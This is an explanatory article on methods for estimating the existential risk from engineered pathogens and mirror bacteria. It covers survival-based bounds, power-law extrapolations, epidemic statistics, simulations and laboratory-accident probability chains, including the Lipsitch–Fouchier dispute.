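# Estimating the existential risk from engineered self-replicating organisms

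## Engineered organisms and the meaning of existential risk

Existential risk from engineered self-replicating organisms is the possibility that an organism people have designed or altered could spread worldwide and end humanity or permanently ruin its future. In practice, the discussion is about viruses and bacteria. No such catastrophe has happened, so researchers in philosophy, biosecurity and forecasting have had to estimate its probability indirectly. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute compared published estimates of the risk of extinction or existential catastrophe from biological causes over roughly the next hundred years, which ranged from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 30. The estimates differ partly because the researchers disagree about the world and partly because they were answering different questions.

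### Why self-replication matters

A chemical spill can poison only as many people as the spilled chemical reaches. When an organism reproduces, its descendants do most of the harm, so the amount first released neither limits the eventual damage nor predicts it well.

An analyst has to estimate both the chance that a released organism establishes itself and how far it then spreads, and cannot determine either from the number of releases alone. Rabbits in Australia are a well-documented example. Settlers brought rabbits there from 1788, but for 70 years those populations either died out or stayed local. In December 1859 a ship reached Melbourne with 24 rabbits for the estate of Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted to hunt them. By 1865 Austin reported having killed 20,000 on his land. The rabbits advanced about 100 kilometres a year and within 50 years occupied an area 13 times the size of their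 native range in Iberia. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared the genes of 62 rabbits from across the mainland and found that 57 belonged to one closely related group, which they traced to Austin's consignment.

Release may also be irreversible. *Invasive alien species management and governance*, a factsheet from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, describes some of the changes that invasive species cause as irreversible. Eradication has worked mainly where populations were small, slow to spread and isolated, as on islands, and the factsheet rates prevention as the most cost-effective option. Engineers usually estimate how often a system fails by watching it fail and repairing it. They may not be able to do this with an organism that nobody can recall,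 because its first serious failure could be the catastrophe whose risk they want to estimate.

An estimate that leaves out the human response, however, will tend to be too high. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) separate "large" risks, such as an asteroid strike, which does global damage from the outset, from "cascading" risks, such as an epidemic, which grow through many moderate steps. A cascade usually gives people more chances to intervene, and when growth is exponential, an early response achieves far more than a late one.

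### Two kinds of organism

An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing organism or virus that people have deliberately altered or designed. Analysts have some evidence to start from here, including related natural diseases and the death tolls of past outbreaks. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the literature, report that researchers consider a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction. The common worry is that biotechnology could produce agents more dangerous than any in nature, and that falling costs could bring such work within reach of small groups. These agents might be released accidentally or deliberately. But to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone, including remote communities, despite efforts to stop it through medicine and public health. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017),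 in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, consider such obstacles good reasons to think the risk is small, but not enough to rule it out.

Analysts also discuss organisms with no natural counterpart, mainly mirror bacteria. The molecules of life have a handedness, as gloves do. DNA and RNA are right-handed and proteins are left-handed (RAND, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, 2026). In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still calls mirror life hypothetical. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), written by 38 scientists, put the capability at least a decade away and argued that nobody should create such organisms because they might cause irreversible harm to people, animals and plants.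 The risk is harder to estimate than that from a pathogen because there are no past outbreaks to study, and a count of human infections would miss damage to the crops and ecosystems on which people depend.

### Existential, extinction and global catastrophic risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely or permanently lose most of its potential for desirable development. Extinction is one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, for instance after a collapse from which it never recovers; reaches technological maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair; or reaches maturity in good shape but then loses its prospects. For a biological disaster, the classes that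 matter most are extinction and unrecovered collapse.

Extinction risk is the narrower risk that humanity dies out. Even this definition must specify premature extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects plain "extinction of the human species" as a definition of existential catastrophe partly because humanity will inevitably die out at some point. Others object to the breadth of Bostrom's definition. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, call the idea of lost long-term potential deeply ambiguous because applying it requires specifying what humanity ought to value, and they prefer to study extinction and mass death directly. The U.S. Code also uses a narrow definition, describing existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A pandemic that killed 95% of humanity and left survivors who never rebuilt would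 be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the American statute.

Global catastrophic risk, the risk of worldwide disaster short of extinction, has no agreed definition. Some definitions set no death toll. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on the duties of states, quotes one for biological events that depends on whether governments and the private sector could together keep control. The definitions that do set a death toll differ widely. One pair of figures comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 took part as experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the tournament's initial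 results.

| Source | Term | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Global catastrophic risk | About 100 million deaths |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Existential risk | The death of every human being |
| 2022 tournament, as reported by Williams | Catastrophe | Death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period |
| 2022 tournament, as reported by Williams | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left |
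| Kemp and colleagues | Global decimation risk | Loss of 10% or more of the population, with severe disruption of systems such as food, within years or decades |
| Kemp and colleagues | Global catastrophic risk | Loss of 25% of the population, with the same disruption and period |

In a world of about 8 billion people, 100 million deaths is a little over 1% of humanity, while the 10% and 25% thresholds mean 800 million and 2 billion. Whether a pandemic like the 1918 influenza counts as a global catastrophe can depend on the threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a range of 1% to 5% for the share of the world's population it killed. The same proportion today would be 80 to 400 million people, which would probably qualify as a global catastrophe under Millett and Snyder-Beattie's definition but fall well short under the tournament's. Kemp and colleagues concede that their cut-offs are partly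 arbitrary. They chose 10% to mark a loss with precedent and 25% to mark an unprecedented one.

### What an estimate has to state

A reader can't interpret an estimate such as "1%" without knowing which outcome, period and cause it covers and what conditions the forecaster assumed.

Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute compare estimates that differ in outcome, date and cause. One is for existential catastrophe by 2120, another for human extinction by 2100, another for a fall of more than 95% in world population by 2100, and another for an "infinite impact" by 2115. The tournament figures in the comparison cover both natural and engineered pathogens, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about 1 in 30, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report it, covers engineered agents alone.

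Authors leave the conditions behind a risk estimate unstated more often than any other part. Tournament participants gave all-things-considered forecasts, so each had to guess privately which safety policies governments would adopt. Two participants who agreed about the biology could therefore give different numbers. Williams suggests asking instead for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a stated policy is in force. Millett and Snyder-Beattie state a different condition, that their models based on historical data do not account for technological change, which they regard as the primary source of future risk.

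Periods can at least be converted. If the chance of an event is p in each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one event in n years is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Teams in the tournament had to forecast whether a non-engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Many started from a historical frequency of about 0.3% a year. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, that rate gives a 21% chance of at least one such event (1 − 0.997^78 ≈ 0.21), and a rate of 0.35% gives 24%. Multiplying 0.3% by 78 gives 23.4%, which is slightly too high because it counts a future with two such pandemics twice. For very small risks, the error from multiplying is negligible, so one in a million per year is almost exactly one in 10,000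 per century.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. This is doubtful for engineered organisms. The annual risk from mirror bacteria is zero until someone can make them. After that, it could rise, or stay near zero if governments prevent their creation. Dividing a century's risk by 100 gives an average that may not match the risk in any actual year.

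### Base rates, reference classes and expected harm

The 0.3% in that calculation is a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past. To calculate one, the analyst must choose a reference class, the set of past cases that seem comparable to the one in question, and most of the argument is about this choice. Tournament teams estimated the base rate for the 1% pandemic at 0.1% to 0.5% a year, depending on how far back they looked and which epidemics they counted. Most forecasters then gave estimates below the historical rate, apparently because they thought medicine and public health had made natural disease less dangerous.

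The teams could not agree on whether to count only confirmed uses of biological weapons or suspected and attempted uses too. Most teams counted only events that would have met the terms of the question, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions. A base rate of zero is weak evidence of safety when the technology is new. Counting a wider class of events provides more data, but the data are less relevant. For example, infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to research that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, but few of those species were comparable to humans, who number 8 billion and have hospitals.

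Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses physics experiments, points out that the word "expected" misleads people. If an experiment has a tiny chance of killing everyone, the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, so in ordinary speech one expects no deaths. Statistically, though, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

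Expected harm depends on whose lives are counted, and Bostrom includes future people. He estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be at least 10^16 more lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. He explicitly assumes that a life's value does not depend on whether the person already exists. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept the same probability and still arrive at a far smaller expected harm.

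All of this arithmetic requires a probability, which may not be available. Bostrom defines probability in this field as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence, so an estimate can be sensible without a record of past frequencies. Other analysts speak of deep uncertainty, in which they cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities to put into it. Kemp and colleagues, writing about climate damage, extend the term to cases where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown.

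### Three families of method

Those who do produce numbers rely on historical data, chains of steps, or human judgement. With historical data, the analyst fits a pattern to past deaths, or to humanity's long record of survival, and extends it to events larger than any on record. With a chain, the analyst breaks the catastrophe into stages and multiplies their probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, for example, calculate the chance of extinction by multiplying the chance that a catastrophe begins, the chance that it then becomes global, and the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. Some methods use human judgement openly, such as tournaments like the one in 2022 and expert elicitation, which collects probability judgements from specialists by a set procedure. The other methods also use it, though less openly, whenever a stage in the chain has no data and the analyst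 has to supply a figure.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used all three methods in a single paper: an informal survey, a chain of probabilities starting with laboratory accidents, and an extrapolation from deaths in war and terrorism. They offered the results as order-of-magnitude guesses. When the results are converted to annual risks, the highest is more than 10,000 times the lowest.

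## Estimates from historical deaths and human survival

Analysts can estimate extinction risk from how long humanity has survived and from how many people past wars, attacks and epidemics have killed.

### The survival argument

The longer a species has lasted, the harder it is to believe that it faces a high risk of extinction every year. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this reasoning to estimate a ceiling on the risk to humanity from all natural causes together. Adding up separate estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards would miss any that nobody has thought of, whereas humanity's survival reflects every natural hazard it has faced, known or unknown.

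Suppose the chance of extinction is p in every year. The oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia date from about 195,000 years ago, so take 200,000 years as the age of the species. The chance of surviving that long is

(1 − p)^200,000

which for small p is almost exactly e^(−200,000p). If p were one in a million, humanity would have had an 82% chance of lasting until now. If p were 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been about two in a billion. To get a bound, the analyst decides how lucky a survival to accept and solves for p:

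- If survival had a 1 in 10 chance, p = ln(10) / 200,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^−5, or about 1 in 87,000 a year.
- If survival had a one in a million chance, p = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10^−5, or about 1 in 14,000 a year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have "modest confidence" that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000 and are nearly certain that it is below 1 in 14,000. An earlier starting date lowers both bounds.

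| Start of the record | Years survived | Bound at a 1 in 10 chance | Bound at a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The estimate in the bottom row is the least reliable because a genus can survive while species within it die out, as *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* did.

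An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given humanity a 10% chance of lasting this long. The probability that the true risk is lower also depends on what one believed about p beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 90%. This hardly matters for the looser bound, because someone would need to have favoured high rates over low ones by a factor of about a million for the evidence not to change their mind.

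The argument also works if the risk varied over time, in which case the calculation limits the average risk over the period. The important assumption is that natural hazards are no more dangerous to people now than they were to their ancestors. If technology and a larger population have made people safer, the bound still holds because it is an upper limit.

An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 comes to about 0.7% over a century, and 1 in 87,000 to about 0.1%. Both are well below the 1 in 30 (about 3%) that Ord, who co-wrote the paper, gives for engineered agents.

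### Survivorship bias

Only a species that has survived long enough to learn how to date fossils can perform this calculation. If that takes 200,000 years, any species that performs it will find that it has survived at least that long, even if it faced a high risk of extinction and survived by luck.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding another random event to the model, the step that makes early humans capable of scientific observation. They recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate given that this step came before extinction. In the simplest version, the step is a single chance event that is equally likely in any year, such as a mutation that made language possible. Even if such a step would normally take billions of years, the 1 in 14,000 bound loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the 1 in 87,000 bound to about 1 in 53,000.

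The effect is small because, if the extinction rate were high, only the species that developed fastest would survive to become observers. Suppose becoming observers takes a million years on average, but species typically die out after 1,000. The few that become observers will do so after about 1,000 years, so their record of survival will be short. Humanity's long record would be surprising if the extinction rate were that high.

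This reasoning fails if development can't be quick. In an extreme version of the model, development always takes a fixed time. If that time is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of survival are informative, and the record no longer excludes extinction rates above 1 in 10,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this version because it treats early development as impossible, when biological and cultural change usually involves chance. They point out that artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence is indirect, because making ornaments is very different from dating fossils, but it does suggest that the timetable was not fixed.

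The paper also compares the bound with evidence that depends much less on humans having been lucky. Fossil studies put the extinction rate for mammals at up to 1.8 per million species per year, far below 1 in 14,000. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Even a generous count of mass extinctions gives 18 in 541 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions come closest to conflicting with the bound, at one every 17,000 years by one estimate, but they don't seem to be extinction events. The most severe of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

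### Engineered organisms and modern conditions

The bound applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and engineered organisms are new. They posed no risk for nearly all of the past 200,000 years, so human survival over that period is no evidence that they are safe. If a hazard has existed for only 50 years, the 1 in 10 standard rules out only annual risks above about 4.5%, a level that would be catastrophic if sustained. Mirror bacteria have no track record, so the method gives no bound for them.

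Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can offer no guarantee about risks such as biological warfare. They still conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Their main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, when, by President Kennedy's estimate, the odds of war were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in that year alone would have been more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. Both inputs are guesses, and they acknowledge that evaluating such risks relies far more on speculation.

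The risk of natural pandemics is hard to estimate from the historical record because long-standing diseases now spread in new conditions. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, criticised earlier, less formal arguments that catastrophic natural pandemics must be rare because almost none have occurred. In Manheim's view, these arguments ignored selection bias in the historical data and changes in the causes of the risk over time. The probability is therefore more uncertain than the earlier analyses implied.

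A species can survive many epidemics that destroy whole communities. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite estimates that some Native American peoples lost almost everyone after exposure to European diseases, with death rates of 95% among the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% among the Western Abenaki. An equally deadly epidemic 100,000 years ago might have killed one isolated band, spread no further and left no archaeological trace, whereas infected people can now carry a disease to distant places by plane.

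Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel could turn a local danger into a global one, but reply that the bound still shows how much modern conditions would need to have raised the risk. Anyone who puts the annual extinction risk from natural disease at more than 1 in 1,000 has to believe that those conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by 870 if the tightest bound is right. This constraint is useful, though it doesn't rule out such a high estimate. Manheim's criticism makes a low estimate less secure but doesn't show that the risk is high.

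Existential risk also includes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and the fossil record is nearly useless for estimating that risk. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and its present global form is much younger. A severe solar storm would have done almost no harm to foragers, but it could now damage power grids, satellites and pipelines. A pandemic might leave most people alive and still interrupt the labour and trade that supply their food. However, people are now far more numerous and widespread, and they have medicine and public health services to protect them. Humans survived for 200,000 years under different conditions, so any estimate of whether these changes raise or lower the risk overall has to be based on present ones.

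### Extrapolating from attacks and wars

The survival argument uses no death tolls. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's third model uses little else. It starts from the finding that casualties in both terrorism and war roughly follow a power law. In its simplest form, the share of events that kill at least x people is

x^(−α)

where α is an exponent estimated from past events. When α is 0.5, each tenfold rise in deaths makes an event about three times rarer (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). The ratio is the same at every scale, so the step from 10 deaths to 10,000 reduces the frequency exactly as much as the step from 10,000 to 10 million. If that holds all the way up, an analyst can learn the ratio from small events and apply it to a disaster that has never happened.

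The pattern has some support, since a few extreme events account for most deaths in these categories. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused the vast majority of American terrorism deaths, and great-power wars caused most war deaths. An average taken only over typical years would miss most of the harm.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended both curves to 5 billion deaths and assumed that one in ten such disasters would eventually lead to extinction, for instance through the breakdown of society.

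| Step | Terrorism | War |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Share of events killing more than 5 billion | (5 billion)^−0.5 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−5 | (5 billion)^−0.41 ≈ 1 × 10^−4 |
| Events per year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share in which biological weapons cause the deaths | All, since the model counts only biological attacks | 10% |
| Share of those disasters that end in extinction | 10% | 10% |
| Annual extinction risk | 1.4 × 10^−6 | 5 × 10^−7 |

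These add up to about 1.9 in a million a year, or roughly 1 in 5,000 over a century. Their informal survey gave a much higher figure, and their laboratory-accident chain gave a lower one.

### Testing the extrapolation

No event in the data comes close to the 5 billion deaths that the model requires. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of one attack a year comes from a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one of these, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone, and it killed five people. A disaster with 5 billion deaths would be a billion times larger. The data on war are better, with 97 conflicts between 1820 and 1997, but even the Second World War killed only around a hundredth of 5 billion people.

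In the terrorism calculation, the formula x^(−α) gives a share of 100% when x is 1, which assumes that every attack kills at least one person. But the same list shows that the annual frequency includes hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody. Counting only the one deadly incident in about 40 years would make the frequency, and therefore the estimated risk, about 40 times lower.

Extrapolating this far also makes the result very sensitive to the exponent, which is estimated from small attacks. With everything else in the terrorism calculation unchanged, an exponent of 0.4 gives an annual risk of about 1.3 × 10^−5, and an exponent of 0.6 gives 1.5 × 10^−7, a nearly ninetyfold difference.

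A power law also allows death tolls larger than the human population. With an exponent of 0.5, about 79% of the attacks that the formula places above 5 billion deaths would kill more than 8 billion people, which is roughly everyone alive. Any power law with an exponent of 1 or less also implies an infinite average death toll. The true curve must therefore depart from the power law at some point, but the historical data can't be used to determine where. A curve that follows a power law through the recorded events and then falls steeply can fit the data and give a far smaller risk of extinction. An analyst could also treat every impossible death toll as meaning that everyone dies, which is no less consistent with the data and would make extinction more likely than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's one in ten.

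The most serious problem with the extrapolation is that it assumes the same process produces attacks that kill a handful of people and attacks that kill billions. Killing billions would almost certainly take something that spreads from person to person, and there is no reason to expect the frequency of such events to follow a trend fitted to attacks that didn't spread.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect that better vaccines and surveillance could reduce the extinction risk by many orders of magnitude, while cheaper biotechnology or a war between great powers could raise it. The model shows that a very small risk is compatible with the history of attacks and wars, but it can't establish that the risk is that small.

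### The statistics of past epidemics

Epidemics are a closer comparison than wars because pathogens reproduce. Epidemic records also go back further. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 had a known duration and death toll. They excluded epidemics that were still active and those ended by vaccines or effective treatments, so that the figures would reflect the diseases themselves.

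Marani and colleagues measured each epidemic by its intensity, meaning the number of deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration in years. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. The intensities spanned a range of almost 10,000 to 1 and fitted a single curve, whose upper part is a power law with an exponent of 0.71. A tenfold rise in intensity therefore makes an epidemic about five times rarer. To allow for unreliable records, they changed each observation at random by up to 50%, refitted the curve 10,000 times, and got similar results.

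They combined the fixed curve for intensity with the number of epidemics recorded in each 20-year window, rather than assuming a constant rate, because the number of epidemics starting per year had varied ninefold. At the rate seen from 2000 to 2019, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should recur about once every 879 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 730 to 1,081 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider consistent with recent trends, such an epidemic would recur about once every 292 years.

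These are corrected figures. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) appeared about a year and a half after the paper, whose abstract originally gave an interval of 400 years, less than half the present one. The corrected text gives a 17% lifetime chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19, had governments done nothing to slow it, but the paper's summary box still has the old figure of 38%. An error more than doubled the estimated frequency of an event that has actually occurred, so estimates for events far outside the record deserve much less trust.

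One widely circulated estimate of this kind comes from a conference abstract with the same title by Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021). It puts the current average recurrence time of a pandemic "killing most of the global population" at less than 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. A press article from the medical school Duke-NUS, *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, presented the 12,000 years as the likely wait for a pandemic that ends all human life. The journal paper does not contain this figure, and the abstract predates the correction.

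Killing most people is also very different from killing everyone. If natural pandemics had caused extinction at a constant rate of once every 12,000 years, humanity's chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been about 6 in 100 million. That rate exceeds even the 1 in 14,000 bound, and defending it would require arguing that modern conditions have made natural disease much more dangerous. If the 12,000 years instead refers to disasters that leave survivors, the rate is consistent with humanity's long survival, because a species can go through several such disasters.

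Measuring epidemics by intensity limits what anyone can infer about extinction. Marani and colleagues chose intensity because it has no fixed maximum, so they didn't have to make assumptions about what happens as the death toll approaches the whole population. But estimates of extinction risk depend on what happens at those death tolls. Intensity also leaves out how long an epidemic lasts, so a very intense epidemic that ended in a week could kill fewer people than a milder one that lasted for years. Even the 1918 influenza, at 5.7 deaths per thousand per year, was only about 1/175 as intense as an epidemic that killed everyone in one year.

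Their results are good evidence that severe natural pandemics are less unusual than recent experience suggests, but poor evidence about engineered pathogens, because the data include none. Many diseases follow a similar curve, but they all evolved naturally. A designed organism might not follow it, since a designer need not be subject to the same limits as natural evolution.

### Simulated pandemics

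Because there have been so few great pandemics, some researchers simulate them. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) uses methods that analysts also apply to floods and earthquakes. The model starts outbreaks in different places, spreads them through simulated populations and travel networks, and applies vaccination and other countermeasures. The researchers then collect the simulated events in a catalogue and calculate how often deaths exceed a given level.

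They estimate from this catalogue that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, and that an event as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2% to 3% chance of happening in any year, or about one every 33 to 50 years. Marani and colleagues estimate an interval of 129 years for an epidemic with COVID-19's observed intensity. The two studies measure size differently, so they are not strictly comparable, but their estimates differ by a factor of about three even for a kind of event that happened recently.

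*Global health 2050*, a 2024 report from a Lancet commission, relied on the simulations for its account of pandemic risk. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), a review by a University of Leeds project on pandemic policy, argued that the simulations contain "historically unrealistic probabilities of very high burden events" and so greatly overestimate average deaths. Most of the researchers work for the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and the code is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter by rerunning the model. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge substantial uncertainty about the most extreme events, but think their average is probably too low because they modelled only some pathogens.

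Earlier averages varied just as much. *Pandemic risk* fitted a curve to historical influenza pandemics and modelled data, and estimated about 720,000 influenza deaths a year. Another analysis estimated 3.3 million deaths a year from outbreaks since 1918. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, a critical review, reports that including the 1918 influenza raised the second figure almost tenfold. Whether a pandemic from before antibiotics should count so heavily depends on the choice of reference class, which more data from ordinary years won't settle.

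Average annual deaths are the right measure for a health ministry deciding how much to spend, but they are nearly useless for estimating extinction risk. An average of 2.5 million deaths a year could come from frequent moderate pandemics that never threaten the species, or from rare ones that nearly destroy it. Madhav and colleagues based their respiratory estimates mainly on influenza viruses and coronaviruses, so their simulated pandemics are variations on diseases people have already survived. To include an engineered organism, a modeller would have to decide how often someone would release one and how deadly it would be, and there is no historical record of either.

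## Estimates built by multiplying steps

Nobody has a record of an engineered organism causing extinction, but there are records of laboratory accidents. An analyst can start from the accidents, list what else would have to go wrong before a catastrophe, and estimate each stage separately. If the stages are A, B and C, the chance that all of them happen is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

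Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier stages have already happened, and those stages change the situation. For example, someone estimating whether an infected laboratory worker would pass on a disease has to include infected workers whose exposure nobody noticed.

The method lets an analyst estimate the probability of events too rare to observe. Three stages that each have a 1 in 100 chance give a 1 in a million chance overall, and a 1 in 100 event may happen often enough to study. For engineered pathogens, though, data exist only for the first stage or two.

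### Two estimates from the same accident reports

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for research expected to make influenza viruses and two coronaviruses more harmful or easier to transmit. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and gave an illustrative two-stage calculation for influenza.

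The first stage is an accidental infection. Reports to the US government showed four such infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. The second stage is global spread from the infected worker, to which epidemic models gave a probability of 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

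They also used records from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 years of full-time work. These figures give a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% a year for each full-time worker, so even a small laboratory could be more dangerous than the first calculation suggests.

Small annual risks add up across laboratories and years. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were working on altered avian influenza viruses in 2017. If each had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in a given year, the chance of at least one pandemic in a decade would be 1.4% to 13%.

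To estimate the death toll, Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the world's population by the share of people infected in past influenza pandemics (24% to 38%) and by a fatality rate of 1% to 60%. They reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because their lowest inputs give about 17 million. Their expected toll of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year also requires a lower figure of roughly that size.

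Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who does this kind of research, objected that the calculation ignored the precautions in the laboratories concerned. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he began with the same accident reports and reduced the risk once for each precaution. He estimated a chance of between 2.5 × 10^−13 and 3 × 10^−12 a year that an infection would occur and spread to someone else. His arithmetic gives a rate per worker, though some summaries quote it as a rate per laboratory. For the ten people with access to the Erasmus facility, it comes to between 2.5 × 10^−12 and 3 × 10^−11 a year, or at most one such event every 33 billion years.

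*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes Daniel Rozell's observation that the estimated interval is more than twice the age of the universe. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the calculation is surely larger than the probability it produced.

### What accounts for the gap

Per laboratory, the two estimates differ by a factor of 30 to 40 million. Fouchier's adjustments account for all of it.

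| Adjustment | Divides the risk by about |
|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, of which the reports had none, and taking the rate as below one in the whole period | 4 |
| Assuming 10 workers in the laboratory, when the average in the reports was 34 | 3.4 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and work in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of workers | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after a known exposure | 5 |
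| Less virus released by a worker who is vaccinated and treated | 100 |
| Quarantine after a possible exposure | 100 |
| Lower transmissibility between people | 2 |

The five adjustments for safeguards multiply to about 1.4 million and the other three to less than 30, so the disagreement is mainly about how far past accident rates apply to a laboratory with extra safeguards. Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed better-equipped laboratories among the reasons their figure might be too high, but did not estimate the effect. Fouchier conceded that no exact number exists for individual measures and assumed a factor of at least 10 for the first group.

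Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called this factor of 10 arbitrary. They also argued that some of the reductions count the same protection twice. Many workers in the accident reports were already vaccinated against the pathogens they handled and received prompt treatment after a suspected exposure, so the 0.2% rate partly reflects those measures. They thought the clinical evidence supported a 5- to 8-fold reduction in the virus released by a treated worker, and only if somebody detected the infection in time.

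They also raised an objection that applied to all of the safeguards. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. That laboratory's equipment and training can't protect people in the laboratory that receives the material, who may not know what they are handling. Fouchier's calculation omits this kind of accident, and even a small chance of one would be far larger than his final estimate.

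The absence of viral infections in the reports is also weaker evidence of a low infection rate than it looks. Fouchier took 1 in 2,044 laboratory-years as the upper limit, but at that rate there would be a 37% chance of recording no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. By the same arithmetic as the survival argument, that chance stays above 5% until the rate reaches about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%. The record is therefore compatible with a rate almost as high as the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace.

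A wider reference class does contain viral infections, including laboratory-associated outbreaks of SARS, a coronavirus disease, in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004. However, Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, report that none of the 11 infections in the American reports, across all biosafety levels, spread to anyone else. This supports Fouchier's view that onward transmission from laboratories is uncommon, but only weakly, because none of the 11 was influenza.

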